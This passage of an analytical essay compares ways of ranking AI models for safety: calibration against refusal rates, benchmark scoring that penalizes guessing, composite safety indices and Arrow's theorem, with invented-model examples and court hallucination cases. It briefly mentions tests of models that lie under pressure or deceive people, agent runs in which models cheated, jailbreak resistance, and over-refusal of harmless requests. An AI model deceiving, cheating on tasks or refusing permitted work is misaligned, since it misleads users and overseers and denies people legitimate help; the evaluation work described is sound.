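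Many safeguards depend on knowing how confident the model is, but some don't. A programmer can run code against a set of tests, and a lawyer can look up a citation, without knowing this. Confidence matters most where checking takes a lot of work and nobody can check everything.

Hu and colleagues also stretch the word a long way. They describe four kinds of miscalibration:

- A model asked for random numbers doesn't produce them at the requested rates. GPT-4o may pick 7 more than 60% of the time when asked for a number from 1 to 10.
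- Its confidence in a claim doesn't match how often such claims are true.
- Its answers to open questions cover too little of the range of good answers, as when its stories all resemble one another.
- It misjudges its own competence, and so uses tools it doesn't need or neglects ones it does.

Of the four kinds of failure, only the second concerns calibration as leaderboards report it. Hu and colleagues present the scheme as a way to diagnose failures and don't claim that one remedy would fix all four, so a good score on the second kind is no evidence about the others.

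Buyers will struggle to find even that score in developers' own documents. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports for all nine gave results on dozens of ability and safety tests but no calibration score. The researchers meant the review as an illustration, and it may have missed isolated cases.

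### Invented citations in court

The best-documented harm from unflagged errors is in the courts. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan penalized two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief citing cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, has since built a public database of similar decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. Apart from a few cases where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, it includes only decisions in which the court found or implied that someone relied on invented material.

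The count stood at 2,334 in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). It was 712 in December 2025, when Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) appeared. The total more than tripled in eleven months, but the number of new cases per quarter is falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He credits better models and tools for most of the decline, and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

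Most of the people caught were representing themselves. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, reviewed the database's US entries in October and found 885 involving self-represented litigants and 587 involving lawyers. In the lawyers' cases that required a payment, the median amount was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. Judge Linda Kevins of New York, quoted in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), warned that invented citations also waste the time and money of the court and the opposing side.

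These cases are good evidence that confident errors get past the people meant to catch them and then cost other people money. They are weaker evidence of how common such errors are, since nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many invented citations went unnoticed. They are weaker still as an argument for calibration, because the people in the database filed invented citations they could have looked up in minutes, and some of them might have ignored a low confidence figure too. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recommends free tools that compare citations with court records, and these tools work no matter how overconfident the model is.

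Hicks also describes a subtler mistake, an argument that hurts the client in a way that is easy to miss. Looking up sources won't catch it, so a reliable warning from the model would be more useful here. Lawyers who use specialist software still need such warnings. In a 2025 study cited by UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), legal research products that retrieve real documents before answering still gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. In medicine, Hu and colleagues cite research in which leading models made things up in 23.4% of reasoning tasks and expressed high confidence even when they did.

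### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that confident errors persist, despite the damage they do, because of the tests that developers compete on. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 tries, so on average it will score higher than a model that says it doesn't know. Developers who train for high scores on such tests will therefore end up with models that guess.

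Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. One of the nine is Humanity's Last Exam, whose leaderboard publishes calibration error next to accuracy. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday "if you know", it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

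Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. The test sets a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, then

expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so answering pays exactly when the model is more likely to be right than the threshold requires. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% means a penalty of 9. (For 75% the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

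The invented models show the effect of the penalty. Model B can answer all 100 questions or withhold the 30 answers in which it has 50% confidence. Model A has 95% confidence in every answer, so it answers all 100 questions.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B, answering everything | Model B, withholding 30 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
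| 9 | −100 | −100 | 20 |

Under ordinary scoring (the top row), Model B loses 15 points by withholding answers it is unsure of. At a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, withholding makes no difference, because a 50% chance of gaining a point exactly offsets a 50% chance of losing one. At higher penalties, withholding scores better than guessing, and the gap grows with the penalty.

Kalai and colleagues want the question to state the threshold so that a model can adjust to it. If the penalty is hidden, whether a cautious model outscores a bold one depends on the penalty chosen. They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, which varies too much between uses for one test to capture.

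In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) use "calibrated" to mean that the probabilities a model assigns to pieces of text fit the statistics of the text it learned from. This is not the sense used here, so the paper does not defeat the case for calibration, as its title might suggest. A model calibrated in their sense will make up facts of the kind that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear there only once, it should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The result applies to models straight after their first stage of training, and it need not hold for a model that has since learned to answer "I don't know".

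### A benchmark that subtracts points for errors

AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, already works roughly as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model gets no search tools. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then sorts each reply into one of four groups: correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) or abstained (a). The score is

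net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Each error cancels one right answer, and this penalty of 1 implies a threshold of 50%. Partial answers and abstentions score zero.

At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5 at its high setting tied for the most right answers, 39%, but it answered 81% of the remaining questions wrongly instead of declining to answer, which works out to a net score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right but had the best score, 4.8, because it guessed less.

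Scores are much higher now. Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the revised version with 67. GPT-6.2 Astra is second to it in accuracy. Both give wrong answers far more often than Google's two Gemini 4 models, whose hallucination rate is only 4%.

Which of these is best depends on the penalty for errors, as with the invented pair. Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 79% of the questions right and 12% wrong. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon gets at least 45% right. The most it could get right is about 66%, because a higher figure would put its net score among the top three. Only about 1% to 2% of its answers are wrong. Claude scores higher when an error cancels one right answer. Gemini would overtake it if an error cancelled between 1.2 and 3.5 right answers, depending on Gemini's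 true accuracy. Many buyers in law or medicine would penalize errors more heavily than that. Claude might also abstain more often if the instructions named a heavier penalty, so the comparison describes how the two behave under this test's rules.

The net score doesn't measure calibration, and it can be the same for two models that behave differently. Models A and B would both score 60, whether or not Model B withheld its doubtful answers. A buyer who wants to know about unflagged errors will learn more from the share of wrong answers than from the net score.

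### Confidence that never varies

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense accept that a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Ranking by calibration error alone would put such a model above Model B, which has a small error but lets users see which answers to check.

By their own definition, a model that hedges on every reply is calibrated if the hedge matches its average accuracy, though they also write that such a model has failed at calibration. Its hedging doesn't separate the answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely, and measuring that ability requires a different metric.

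One candidate is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Model A scores 0.5, the same as chance, because all its answers tie. Model B scores 0.78. Calibration error doesn't measure this difference, but AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences and so ignores whether they are accurate. If Model B assigned 99% and 90% where it now assigns 95% and 50%, its AUROC would stay at 0.78 and its users would trust far too many wrong answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployment, but it is arguably more useful for someone who has time to check 30 answers out of 100 and needs to choose which ones.

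Defenders can reply that a confidence figure that never varies is still useful if it is accurate, because it helps people decide whether to use the model at all. Suppose Model A gave 80% confidence to every answer instead of 95%. At a penalty of 9, answering is worthwhile only above 90% confidence, so Model A would withhold every answer and score 0 instead of −100. Model B scores 20, so accurate confidence accounts for 100 points of its original 120-point lead, and the ability to sort answers accounts for the other 20. At a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%, so Model A would still answer everything and score 20, the same as it does with 95% confidence. Model B scores 50, and its whole 30-point lead comes from sorting.

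The reply works for uses where errors are so serious that the main decision is whether to rely on the model. For other uses, the objection is right and the view needs amending. A buyer should require confidence that is both accurate and informative, and look for a measure of each.

### Calibration and malicious users

Calibration does nothing to stop misuse, and it makes a model more dependable for everyone, including someone planning an attack. Knowing which steps to double-check helps an attacker following a dangerous procedure as much as it helps a chemist.

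The ten-step task shows roughly how much this could matter. Suppose that 1,000 malicious users each ask for a ten-step plan, that the models are as accurate on these plans as on ordinary questions, and that each user can fix any step the model flags. Model A helps 30 of them, and about 3 end up with a fully correct plan. Model B helps 120, and about 72 do. Model B gives harmful help four times as often but produces about 22 times as many working plans.

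This is an artificial case, and real attackers can't fix every doubtful step. Defenders of putting calibration first can also answer that a model's mistakes make a poor safeguard, because they hurt honest users in the same proportion and disappear as models improve. At 99% accuracy per step, about 90% of ten-step plans would be correct even if the model flagged no doubtful steps.

Hu and colleagues reply, more ambitiously, that refusal is itself a matter of calibration. When a model decides whether to answer a request, it implicitly estimates the probability that answering will cause harm. If the estimate is too high, the model refuses harmless requests, and if it is too low, the model helps with dangerous ones. A model with accurate estimates could be both safer and less annoying.

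This is partly right as a description of over-refusal, but it doesn't make calibration the deciding measure. Published calibration scores come from factual questions, and a model could judge its own chemistry answers very well while judging poorly who is asking and why. Even a perfect estimate of the risk doesn't settle whether the model should answer. A 2% chance of harm may be acceptable when the harm is an insult and indefensible when it is an epidemic. Hu and colleagues themselves separate calibration from alignment, noting that a model may predict the consequences of an action accurately without acting as people would want.

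The safest position for people who put calibration first is to concede that refusal comes first for the most dangerous requests. They would require a minimum refusal rate on those requests and use calibration to choose among the models that meet it. They would then disagree with people who put refusal first mainly about how high that minimum should be.

### Different measures, different rankings

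A buyer who puts calibration first still has to choose how to measure it, and the choice can change which model ranks higher. For example, a third invented model gets 90 of 100 questions right and assigns 100% confidence to every answer. Its calibration error is 10 points, far worse than Model B's 1.8, and all 10 of its errors are unflagged, compared with 5 for Model B. Yet its Brier score is better, at 0.100 against Model B's 0.122, because it makes fewer mistakes overall.

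In 2024, Ren and colleagues measured how far this happens with real models by comparing chat models' calibration with their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Ranking the models by Brier score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a correlation of 95.5%. For root mean square calibration error, the correlation with accuracy was only 20.1%. For image-recognition models, the two correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%.

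The Brier score improves as a model gets more answers right, because its refinement term shrinks. Ren and colleagues concluded that the score is "highly misleading" for comparing different models. A developer could report a better Brier score as progress on safety when the model had only become more accurate.

The algebra behind this result still holds, but the exact percentages come from 2024 models, and the recent arguments for calibration don't include newer figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense ran no new experiments, but they see a strength in the Brier score that Ren and colleagues pass over. A model can push its calibration error toward zero by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence, whereas its Brier score keeps improving until each stated probability matches the true frequency. The two also point out that calibration error depends on how the evaluator groups the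 answers. Suppose a model gives half its answers 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives the other half 70% confidence and gets 90% of them right. Its calibration error is 20 points if the evaluator keeps the two halves apart, and zero if the evaluator puts them in one group.

Some later evidence fits Ren and colleagues' finding that calibration error has little to do with ability. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), in which the larger models were no better calibrated. That study examined how errors build up as a model writes, not confidence in factual answers, so it supports the general idea but doesn't confirm the 20.1% figure. Hu and colleagues use it to argue that calibration won't improve by itself as models become more capable, and they add that some forms of later training make it worse.

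The models that Ren and colleagues compared ranged from very small ones to some of the largest open models of the time, so differences in accuracy were bound to dominate the Brier score. The models on a buyer's shortlist are usually much closer in accuracy. Models A and B are equally accurate, and their Brier scores differ only because they assign confidence differently. For such a shortlist, the Brier score is a good single measure because it rewards confidence that is both accurate and informative. For a leaderboard that mixes weak and strong models, calibration error is the better guide, used alongside AUROC to identify any model whose confidence never varies.

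## The case for averaging the metrics into one safety index

Another way to choose between Model A and Model B is to give neither measure priority, combine the two into one score and pick the model with the higher total. The evaluator puts each measure on a scale where higher is better and chooses a weight w for refusal, between 0 and 1:

composite index = w × refusal rate + (1 − w) × calibration score

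The simplest calibration score is 100 minus the calibration error. Model A then scores 97 for refusal and 85 for calibration, and Model B scores 88 and 98.2.

### Why buyers and the public might want one figure

Few people can compare dozens of models on every test. The safety index from Artificial Analysis covers 56 models and combines five evaluations, so it condenses up to 280 separate results into one ranking. A hospital manager or a legislator can follow that ranking much more easily than the separate results.

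An index also makes it harder for a developer to advertise only its best result. Model A's maker would naturally publish its refusal rate and Model B's maker its calibration error, and both claims would be true. Developers also have many benchmarks to choose from. In *HELM Safety*, a 2024 index from Stanford, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues cite a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used in evaluations of leading models by March 2024. *Libra-Leaderboard* (2024) extends the argument by ranking models on safety and capability together, because some do very well on performance tests despite problems with bias, misinformation and harmful replies.

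Developers have also become less open in general. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). This is only indirect support, since the largest gaps were in disclosure about training data, computing resources and effects after release, not safety results.

Supporters add that a published formula is much easier to challenge than a private judgment. When OpenAI's leadership decides that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, outsiders can't repeat the reasoning with different priorities. Expert grades are more open but still hard to recompute. One example is Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies rather than models. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, seven experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators,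 and the final grades are averages of their assessments. A panel like this can judge things that no test measures, such as how a company governs itself. But a reader who thinks the experts gave too much credit for good paperwork can't change one number and see how the grades change.

The most fundamental argument for an index is that anyone who chooses between conflicting measures is already weighing them. A buyer who picks Model B has decided, even if only implicitly, that 13.2 points of calibration are worth more than nine points of refusal. With an index, the weights are at least written down, so other people can dispute them.

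### How existing indices work

The Risk Index from the Center for AI Safety comes closest to combining the two measures. It averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. Three of the tests measure how useful a model is for virology questions that could serve research or harm, how well it resists jailbreaks, and how overconfident it is on Humanity's Last Exam. The other three measure whether pressure can make the model lie, whether it deceives people in text-based scenarios, and whether it causes deliberate harm in text adventure games. When the index launched in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first with 33.6 and Gemini 3 Pro ranked ninth.

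Calibration therefore makes up a sixth of the total. If calibration error is measured in percentage points, a model with an error of 51 points would score about five points worse than an otherwise identical model with an error of 20.

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on December 1, 2026, does not include calibration. It combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether models still refuse when users apply common adversarial techniques. Every model gets harmful and harmless requests about the same types of harm. The score is a weighted mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with refusal weighted more heavily because the harms are serious.

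For its index, Artificial Analysis chose harms that almost everyone condemns, that have no legitimate use, and that its industry partners considered most worrying. They include cyberattacks, child abuse, self-harm, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The company deliberately omitted bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. It plans to add such areas later. This is a sensible way to start, because people who disagree about politics can still agree on how a model should respond to a request for nerve gas. It also means the index covers the part of safety that is easiest to score. The company doesn't list overconfidence among its examples of risk, even for future versions.

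With this formula, the choice of weights doesn't change how the two invented models rank. Model A refuses 97% of harmful requests and answers 97% of harmless ones, so it scores 97 under any weights. Model B's rates are 88% and 97%, so it always scores lower. Model A wins because the index leaves out calibration, on which it is worse.

A mean of this kind can also overrate extreme models. If it is an arithmetic mean, a model that refuses everything gets 100 on one part and zero on the other, and the extra weight on refusal lifts its total above 50, whereas its score under Youden's J would be zero. Artificial Analysis also tests models under different conditions, using the developers' own services for proprietary models but running open-weight models without any safety filter, since a determined attacker could remove one. A company that plans to run an open-weight model behind a filter should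 expect better protection than the score suggests.

The same company has another index that counts calibration and not refusal. Artificial Analysis designed its Decision Index for models that choose from a fixed set of options and give a probability for each. Its six tests have published weights of 30%, 15%, 10%, 15%, 15% and 15%. On five of the tests, each answer scores

50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

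where p is the model's probability for the option it chose, and c is 1 if that option is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer earns between 50 and 100 points, and a wrong one between 50 and 0, depending on how confident the model was. Averaged over all the answers, this becomes

50 × (1 + accuracy − Brier score)

Model A's 100 factual answers would score 80.9 by this formula and Model B's would score 83.9. The models are equally accurate, so the difference comes entirely from their Brier scores. A buyer who relied on only one Artificial Analysis index would choose Model A if it were the Safety Index and Model B if it were the Decision Index. Neither result is wrong, because the indices have different purposes, but the "one comparable figure" depends on what each index is designed to compare.

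Kaiyom and colleagues built HELM Safety from five benchmarks covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. They scaled each score from 0 to 1 and took the plain mean. Like the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, HELM Safety does not measure calibration. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first among the 24 models in the original version. The researchers warned that even the best models would very likely behave unsafely at times, because the tests didn't cover every risk, or any one risk in depth. Later versions expanded to 81 models, and Stanford AIMS Lab now marks the HarmBench and XSTest components as saturated, meaning that too many models do well on them for the scores to tell the models apart.

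In a plain average, a saturated test, on which all the models score about 95, has almost no influence on the ranking even though it keeps its full weight in the formula. In *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025), the average score was 95.7% for misinformation but only 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. With an average that high, models can't differ much on misinformation unless a few do very badly.

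### What the weights do to Model A and Model B

For an index that does include both measures, the ranking of the invented pair depends on the weight.

| Weight on refusal | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 88.0 | 95.7 | Model B |
| 0.50 | 91.0 | 93.1 | Model B |
| 0.75 | 94.0 | 90.6 | Model A |
| 0.90 | 95.8 | 89.0 | Model A |

Model A leads by 9 points on refusal and trails by 13.2 on calibration. If w is the weight on refusal, the two models tie when 9w = 13.2(1 − w), or at w ≈ 0.59. It is reasonable to weight the metrics equally, which favors Model B, or to give refusal twice the weight of calibration, which favors Model A.

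Equal weights on tests are not equal weights on the properties behind them, though they sound neutral and many index makers use them. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, for instance, describes an overall grade that gives every dimension the same weight. Suppose Models A and B take the Center for AI Safety's six tests and tie on the three about conduct. On the virology test, Model A gives dangerous help 3% of the time and Model B 12%, the same rates as on harmful requests in general. If they also tie on jailbreaks, Model B's average is 0.7 points better because it is better calibrated. If Model A is instead nine points better on jailbreaks, its average is 0.8 points better. In that second case, two of the six tests reward resistance to harmful requests and only one rewards calibration, so refusal gets two-thirds of the weight the two properties share. That ratio comes from which tests happened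 to be on the list, not from anyone's view about safety.

Rescaling can change the ranking even when the tests and the weights stay the same. Scores on one test may run from 80 to 100 and on another from 40 to 100, so evaluators often convert each score to its position between the lowest and highest in the pool:

rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

This stops the test with the wider spread from dominating the average. Suppose refusal rates in a pool that includes Models A and B run from 80 to 100, and calibration scores run from 40 to 100.

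| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, rescaled | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Calibration, rescaled | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Model A now has the higher index, though neither model has changed and the weights are still equal. Dividing refusal by a range of 20 and calibration by a range of 60 makes one point of refusal count as much as three points of calibration. This is equivalent to putting a weight of 0.75 on refusal in the original scores, above the break-even value of 0.59.

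The result can also depend on models that nobody is considering buying. If the pool gains a poor model that refuses only 40% of harmful requests and has a calibration score within the existing range, the range for refusal becomes 60 points, the same as for calibration. Model A's average rises to 0.85 and Model B's to about 0.89, so Model B leads again. A developer could therefore change the order of its two strongest rivals by submitting a bad model.

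Fixed scales, such as 0 to 100 for every metric, avoid this problem, but someone still has to decide that a point on one scale matters as much as a point on the other. That decision is easy to miss because refusal and calibration are both measured in percentage points, but the shared unit doesn't make them equally important.

### What Arrow's theorem adds

Social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, deals with a very similar problem. Each measure ranks the models as a voter ranks candidates, and the index is the voting rule. An evaluator who distrusts the scales could ignore the scores and use only these rankings, but that creates a different problem.

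Take a third invented model, Model C, which refuses 80% of harmful requests and has a calibration error of 8 points. Add a third measure as well, such as how honestly each model reports on its own work, and suppose the rankings are these:

| Rank | Refusal | Calibration | Honest reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| 2 | Model B | Model C | Model A |
| 3 | Model C | Model A | Model B |

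Comparing the models in pairs, with the majority of measures deciding each pair, doesn't identify a best model. Model A beats Model B on refusal and honest reporting, B beats C on refusal and calibration, and C beats A on calibration and honest reporting. Whichever model the buyer picks, another beats it on two of the three measures.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. His theorem concerns any rule that takes the rankings from two or more measures and produces one overall ranking of three or more models. The overall ranking may contain ties but not cycles. Arrow asked for four conditions:

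- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every measure ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the measures order those two, not on where any other model stands.
- No single measure settles the overall order of every pair regardless of the rest.

He proved that no rule can meet all four. In one standard proof, a group of measures is decisive if the overall ranking must follow the group whenever those measures agree. The second condition makes the full set of measures decisive. The proof then uses a pattern like the cycle above to show that any decisive group of two or more measures contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating this step leaves a single measure that always determines the overall ranking, which the fourth condition forbids.

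*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of impossibility theorems, classes Arrow's theorem as a trade-off because a designer can have some of the desirable properties but not all. Pairwise majority voting meets the four conditions but can produce a cycle. Rescaling to the pool violates the third condition, as the example of the poor model showed. A strict calibration-first rule, which uses refusal rate only to break exact ties, violates the fourth. Supporters of that rule would accept this, since they want calibration to decide.

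Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a choice between only two models. There is no other model that could affect the comparison, and a cycle needs at least three. Counting how many measures favor each model therefore meets all of Arrow's conditions. Models A and B differ only on refusal and calibration, so the count is one each, and a tie doesn't help a buyer who must pick one. The choice is hard because there is no agreed exchange rate between refusal and calibration.

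Averaging scores can avoid Arrow's theorem even with many models, because an average uses the size of each difference, while the theorem applies to rules that use only the order. On fixed scales, Model A's total depends only on Model A's results, so adding or removing another model can't change how it compares with Model B. *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) cites the economist Amartya Sen's 1970 work as the extension from rankings to numerical scores. Sen found that the impossibility returns, even with numerical scores, if an evaluator can stretch or shift each measure's scale separately without losing anything meaningful. Averaging therefore avoids the impossibility only for someone who can say how many points on one scale equal a point on the other.

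The first condition can also be relaxed, since real measures may never produce the combinations of rankings that cause the problem. Suppose the models can be placed on a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Such rankings are called single-peaked, and majority voting on them can't produce a cycle if the number of measures is odd. Among any three models, the one between the other two on the line is never ranked last of the three. In the example above, each model is last on one measure, so no such line exists.

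*Beyond Arrow* (2026) studies when structure of this kind makes it possible to combine benchmark results, with an example from HELM's results on the general-knowledge test MMLU. That is encouraging for indices of ability, but safety results may have less of this structure. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) needed three factors to explain most of the variation between models.

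### Diversity against stability

In 2024, Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt applied Arrow's theorem to benchmarks that combine many tasks. *Beyond Arrow* summarizes their main result as a trade-off between diversity and stability. A benchmark is diverse if its tasks rank the models differently, and stable if the overall ranking stays the same after changes that shouldn't matter, such as adding a weak model. The more the task rankings differ, the more easily such a change can reorder the models.

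If an index combined two refusal tests and Model A did better on both, Model A would come first under any weights and any rescaling. The ranking would be stable, but the second test would add little. An index of refusal and calibration covers more of what a buyer cares about, which is why its ranking of the invented pair changed with the weights, the scales and the addition of a poor model.

People want an index to settle conflicts between measures, but its ranking is least stable when the measures conflict, which is a problem for the case for using one. An index that mostly measures one thing, such as the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, should produce a steadier ranking than one as varied as the Center for AI Safety's, but it gives less information about a model's other weaknesses.

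### How far the defenders' reply goes

Defenders of indices can accept all of this and ask evaluators to publish the weights, remove dominated models before calculating the index, and report how the ranking changes over a range of weights.

Removing dominated models works well when there are some to remove. Gray Swan publishes its safety results separately for each measure, so a reader can check whether one model dominates another.

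| Model | Chemical misuse, chance of a break per attempt | Biological misuse, chance of a break per attempt | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is best on all three measures and Gemini 4 Neon is worst, so any average with positive weights ranks Astra first and Neon last. But as more measures are added, one model is less likely to beat another on all of them. GPT-6.2 Sol has a slightly lower hallucination rate than GPT-6.2 Astra, 55% against 59%, so adding that one measure makes the choice of weights matter again.

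A range of weights is more informative than a single ranking, but it can make a result look more secure than it is. The five current models compared in the first section are an example. An equal-weight average of their harm scores and hallucination rates, where lower is better, puts Gemini 4 Carbon first, well ahead of the models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hallucination rate is again only a rough substitute for calibration. The table also gives the averages after rescaling each measure to the pool, with and without Gemini 4 Argon. On these figures Gemini 4 Carbon dominates Gemini 4 Argon, so the recommended practice would remove Gemini 4 Argon.

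| Model | Plain average | Rescaled, all five models | Rescaled, without Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 11.8 | 0.50 | removed |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 35.5 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 36.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 36.3 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

With the original scores, Gemini 4 Carbon stays ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra until the harm score has about 95% of the weight. If we remove Gemini 4 Argon and rescale the scores, the two models tie at equal weights, even though neither model has changed. Removing a dominated model doesn't affect how the others compare when the scales are fixed, but it can when the scales depend on which models are in the pool, so an evaluator who plans to remove dominated models should fix the scales first.

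Averages also hide weak spots, and publishing the weights doesn't fix that. *A Safety Report*, an evaluation of somewhat older models, gives GPT-5.2 an average safe rate of 91.59% and Gemini 3 Pro 88.06%. Most models did well on its refusal tests, but Qwen3-VL scored only 45% on a test of social bias. A model that scores 45% on one test and 95% on four others averages 85%, which doesn't reveal the serious fault.

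One remedy is to use the harmonic mean, which penalizes imbalance between scores. For two scores x and y, it is 2xy/(x + y), and the lower score has more influence on it. HiveTrace uses it to rank guardrail filters, which are programs that screen text for harmful content, by combining two rates: the share of harmful content they catch and the share of safe content they let through. A filter that blocks everything gets zero, whereas a plain average would give it 50. For Models A and B, the harmonic means of the refusal and calibration scores are 90.6 and 92.8, close to the plain averages because all the scores are high. The ranking also still depends on the choice of scale, since the rescaled scores have harmonic means of 0.80 and 0.57, which put Model A back in front.

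Publishing the formula also gives developers a target. If Model A's developer made it state 80% confidence for every answer, its equal-weight index would rise from 91.0 to 98.5, above Model B's 93.1, but its stated confidence would be no more useful for finding errors. An index that used the Brier score would be harder to game in this way.

Index makers can help prevent gaming by changing the tests, but each change makes new scores hard to compare with old ones, and such comparisons are part of the reason for having an index. Artificial Analysis (2026) faced this trade-off with its Intelligence Index, which measures ability. It held back updates to keep the index stable while several major models came out. In September it replaced a science test that had become too easy, added two others and gave more weight to tests whose questions it keeps private.

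Even a well-maintained index needs a margin of error. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives each system a single grade and warns of "substantial uncertainty" from the choice of prompts, mistakes by the models that grade the replies, and variation in a system's replies to the same prompt. A two-point lead, like Model B's at equal weights, could easily be smaller than the margin of error.

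The defenders' reply therefore answers the complaint that an index hides arbitrary choices, but it doesn't establish the right weights. An index would be most useful if it reported, for each pair of close rivals, the exchange rate at which they tie. Model A is the better choice if one point of refusal is worth more than about 1.5 points of calibration, and Model B is better if it is worth less. Between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, the figure is about 18 points of hallucination rate for each point of harm score. Unlike a weight, an exchange rate stated in the original units doesn't change with rescaling or with the other models in the pool. A law firm that uses a model for research and a company that runs a public chatbot could reasonably disagree about whether a point of refusal is worth more than 1.5 points of calibration, but a public index has to rank the models the same way for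 both.

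## The case for weighing errors by their cost in each deployment

The last approach leaves the choice between Model A and Model B to each deployer, meaning the organization that puts a model to use, rather than naming an overall winner. Its supporters want evaluators to publish refusal rate, calibration and other measures separately. Each deployer would then pick the model whose errors would do the least harm in its own setting. A clinic and the operator of a public chatbot could both be right to choose different models.

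On this view, each of the other three rules suits only some deployments. Refusal should come first where many users are hostile and a harmful reply could do great damage, and calibration where almost nobody is hostile and staff act on the answers. An index with fixed weights suits a deployment where the weights match the harm each kind of error would do.

### What NIST leaves to the deployer

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar position in its AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, and NIST accepts that they can conflict. Analysis can show that two measures conflict and by how much, but not how an organization should resolve the conflict. NIST writes that the choice depends on the values at stake in the setting, and that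 the organization should be open about it and able to justify it.

NIST's *Manage*, part of a playbook that accompanies the framework, advises organizations to judge trade-offs by real uses and their effects. It defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences, which is the basis of any expected-cost calculation.

NIST does, however, give the most urgent priority to risks of serious injury or death, and it describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". People who favor a minimum refusal rate could cite both points.

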